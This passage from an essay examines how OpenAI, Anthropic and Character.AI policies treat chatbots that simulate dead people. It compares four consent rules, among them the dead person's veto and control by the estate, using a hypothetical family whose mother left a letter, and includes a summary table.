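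OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban impersonation, listing it with deceit, fraud, scams and spam. They also ban using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Neither clause mentions the dead. The second applies only if people could be confused, so a clearly labelled simulation of someone who never consented seems to be allowed. OpenAI's 2023 rule, which Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska quote, had much the same effect. A chatbot simulating a real person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label, unless the person was a historical public figure.

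OpenAI let the estates of dead public figures opt out of its video app Sora, but it did not design this option for private families. The company also saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting such public figures, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans impersonating real people to mislead an audience, and exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". It doesn't mention the dead. A company that builds a consumer chatbot on Anthropic's models must tell users they are talking with AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. A memorial company could meet this disclosure rule with one line of text on the screen, regardless of what the dead person had wanted.

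Character.AI has the strictest wording. Its guidelines, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Impersonation Prohibition*, forbid impersonating "public figures or private individuals" and using anyone's name or persona without permission or outside "permissible contexts". They don't define those contexts, and the clause doesn't specify who can give permission for a dead person. Users have made bots of dead people anyway. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2024 the BBC found several that imitated the British teenagers Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell.

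Apart from Character.AI's permission clause, these policies mainly protect people from mistaking a simulation for a real person. The daughter knows she is talking with a simulation. If she pastes her mother's messages into a general chatbot and tells nobody, she probably doesn't break either OpenAI's or Anthropic's rule on impersonation, regardless of her mother's letter.

### The family under each rule

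The mother's letter allowed an archive, forbade any chatbot that makes up new words for her, and didn't mention a third-person model.

Under the dead person's veto, the provider first checks what the mother refused. Her refusal rules out both the company's first-person model and the daughter's private chatbot, even if the siblings agree to ignore it. The archive can go ahead. She didn't refuse a third-person model, so her children can decide on that. It is less clear whether the daughter may write the apology herself and have a cloned voice read it. The letter doesn't literally forbid this, because no chatbot would make up the words. But the mother evidently objected to new words in her name, and a provider that took her seriously would probably refuse to supply the voice.

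If the estate has control, the son decides as executor. He may follow the letter but doesn't have to. He can sign with the company and either let its model apologise to his sister or keep her from using it. He can also forbid her private chatbot while running a very similar one himself, or close the archive that their mother wanted. This may change once he has distributed the property. If he and his sister inherit equal shares, neither holds more than half of the rights, so neither can approve anything new without the other.

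If the mourner's needs come first, the provider has to ask what would help the daughter over the next few years. The letter matters only if going against it would trouble her later. Nobody has good long-term evidence on whether a simulated apology helps, so a careful provider might offer one planned conversation, preferably with a therapist, and wait some weeks before offering another. If she became dependent, the provider would end the conversations, even if she begged to continue. Her brother is a mourner too, and by the same reasoning the provider might offer him a different model or none.

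Under joint consent, the provider can offer only the archive, because that is all the mother agreed to. Her children may listen to it if the son approves as executor, but neither has to. Joint consent rules out the first-person models, and also the third-person model, because she never agreed to it.

| Option | Dead person's veto | Control by the estate | Mourner's needs first | Joint consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
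| Archive of her recordings | Yes | If the son agrees | If it helps | If the son agrees |
| Third-person model | The siblings decide | If the son agrees | If it helps | No |
| The company's first-person model | No | If the son signs | If it helps | No |
| The daughter's chatbot that apologises | No | If the son agrees | Perhaps, with limits | No |

The veto and joint consent differ here mainly over the third-person model, but they would differ far more if the mother had left no letter. The veto would then let her children choose any of the four options, including the chatbot that apologises. Joint consent would forbid all four, even the archive of her own recordings. Most people leave no such letter, so a provider choosing between the two rules is mostly deciding what to allow when the dead person left no instructions.
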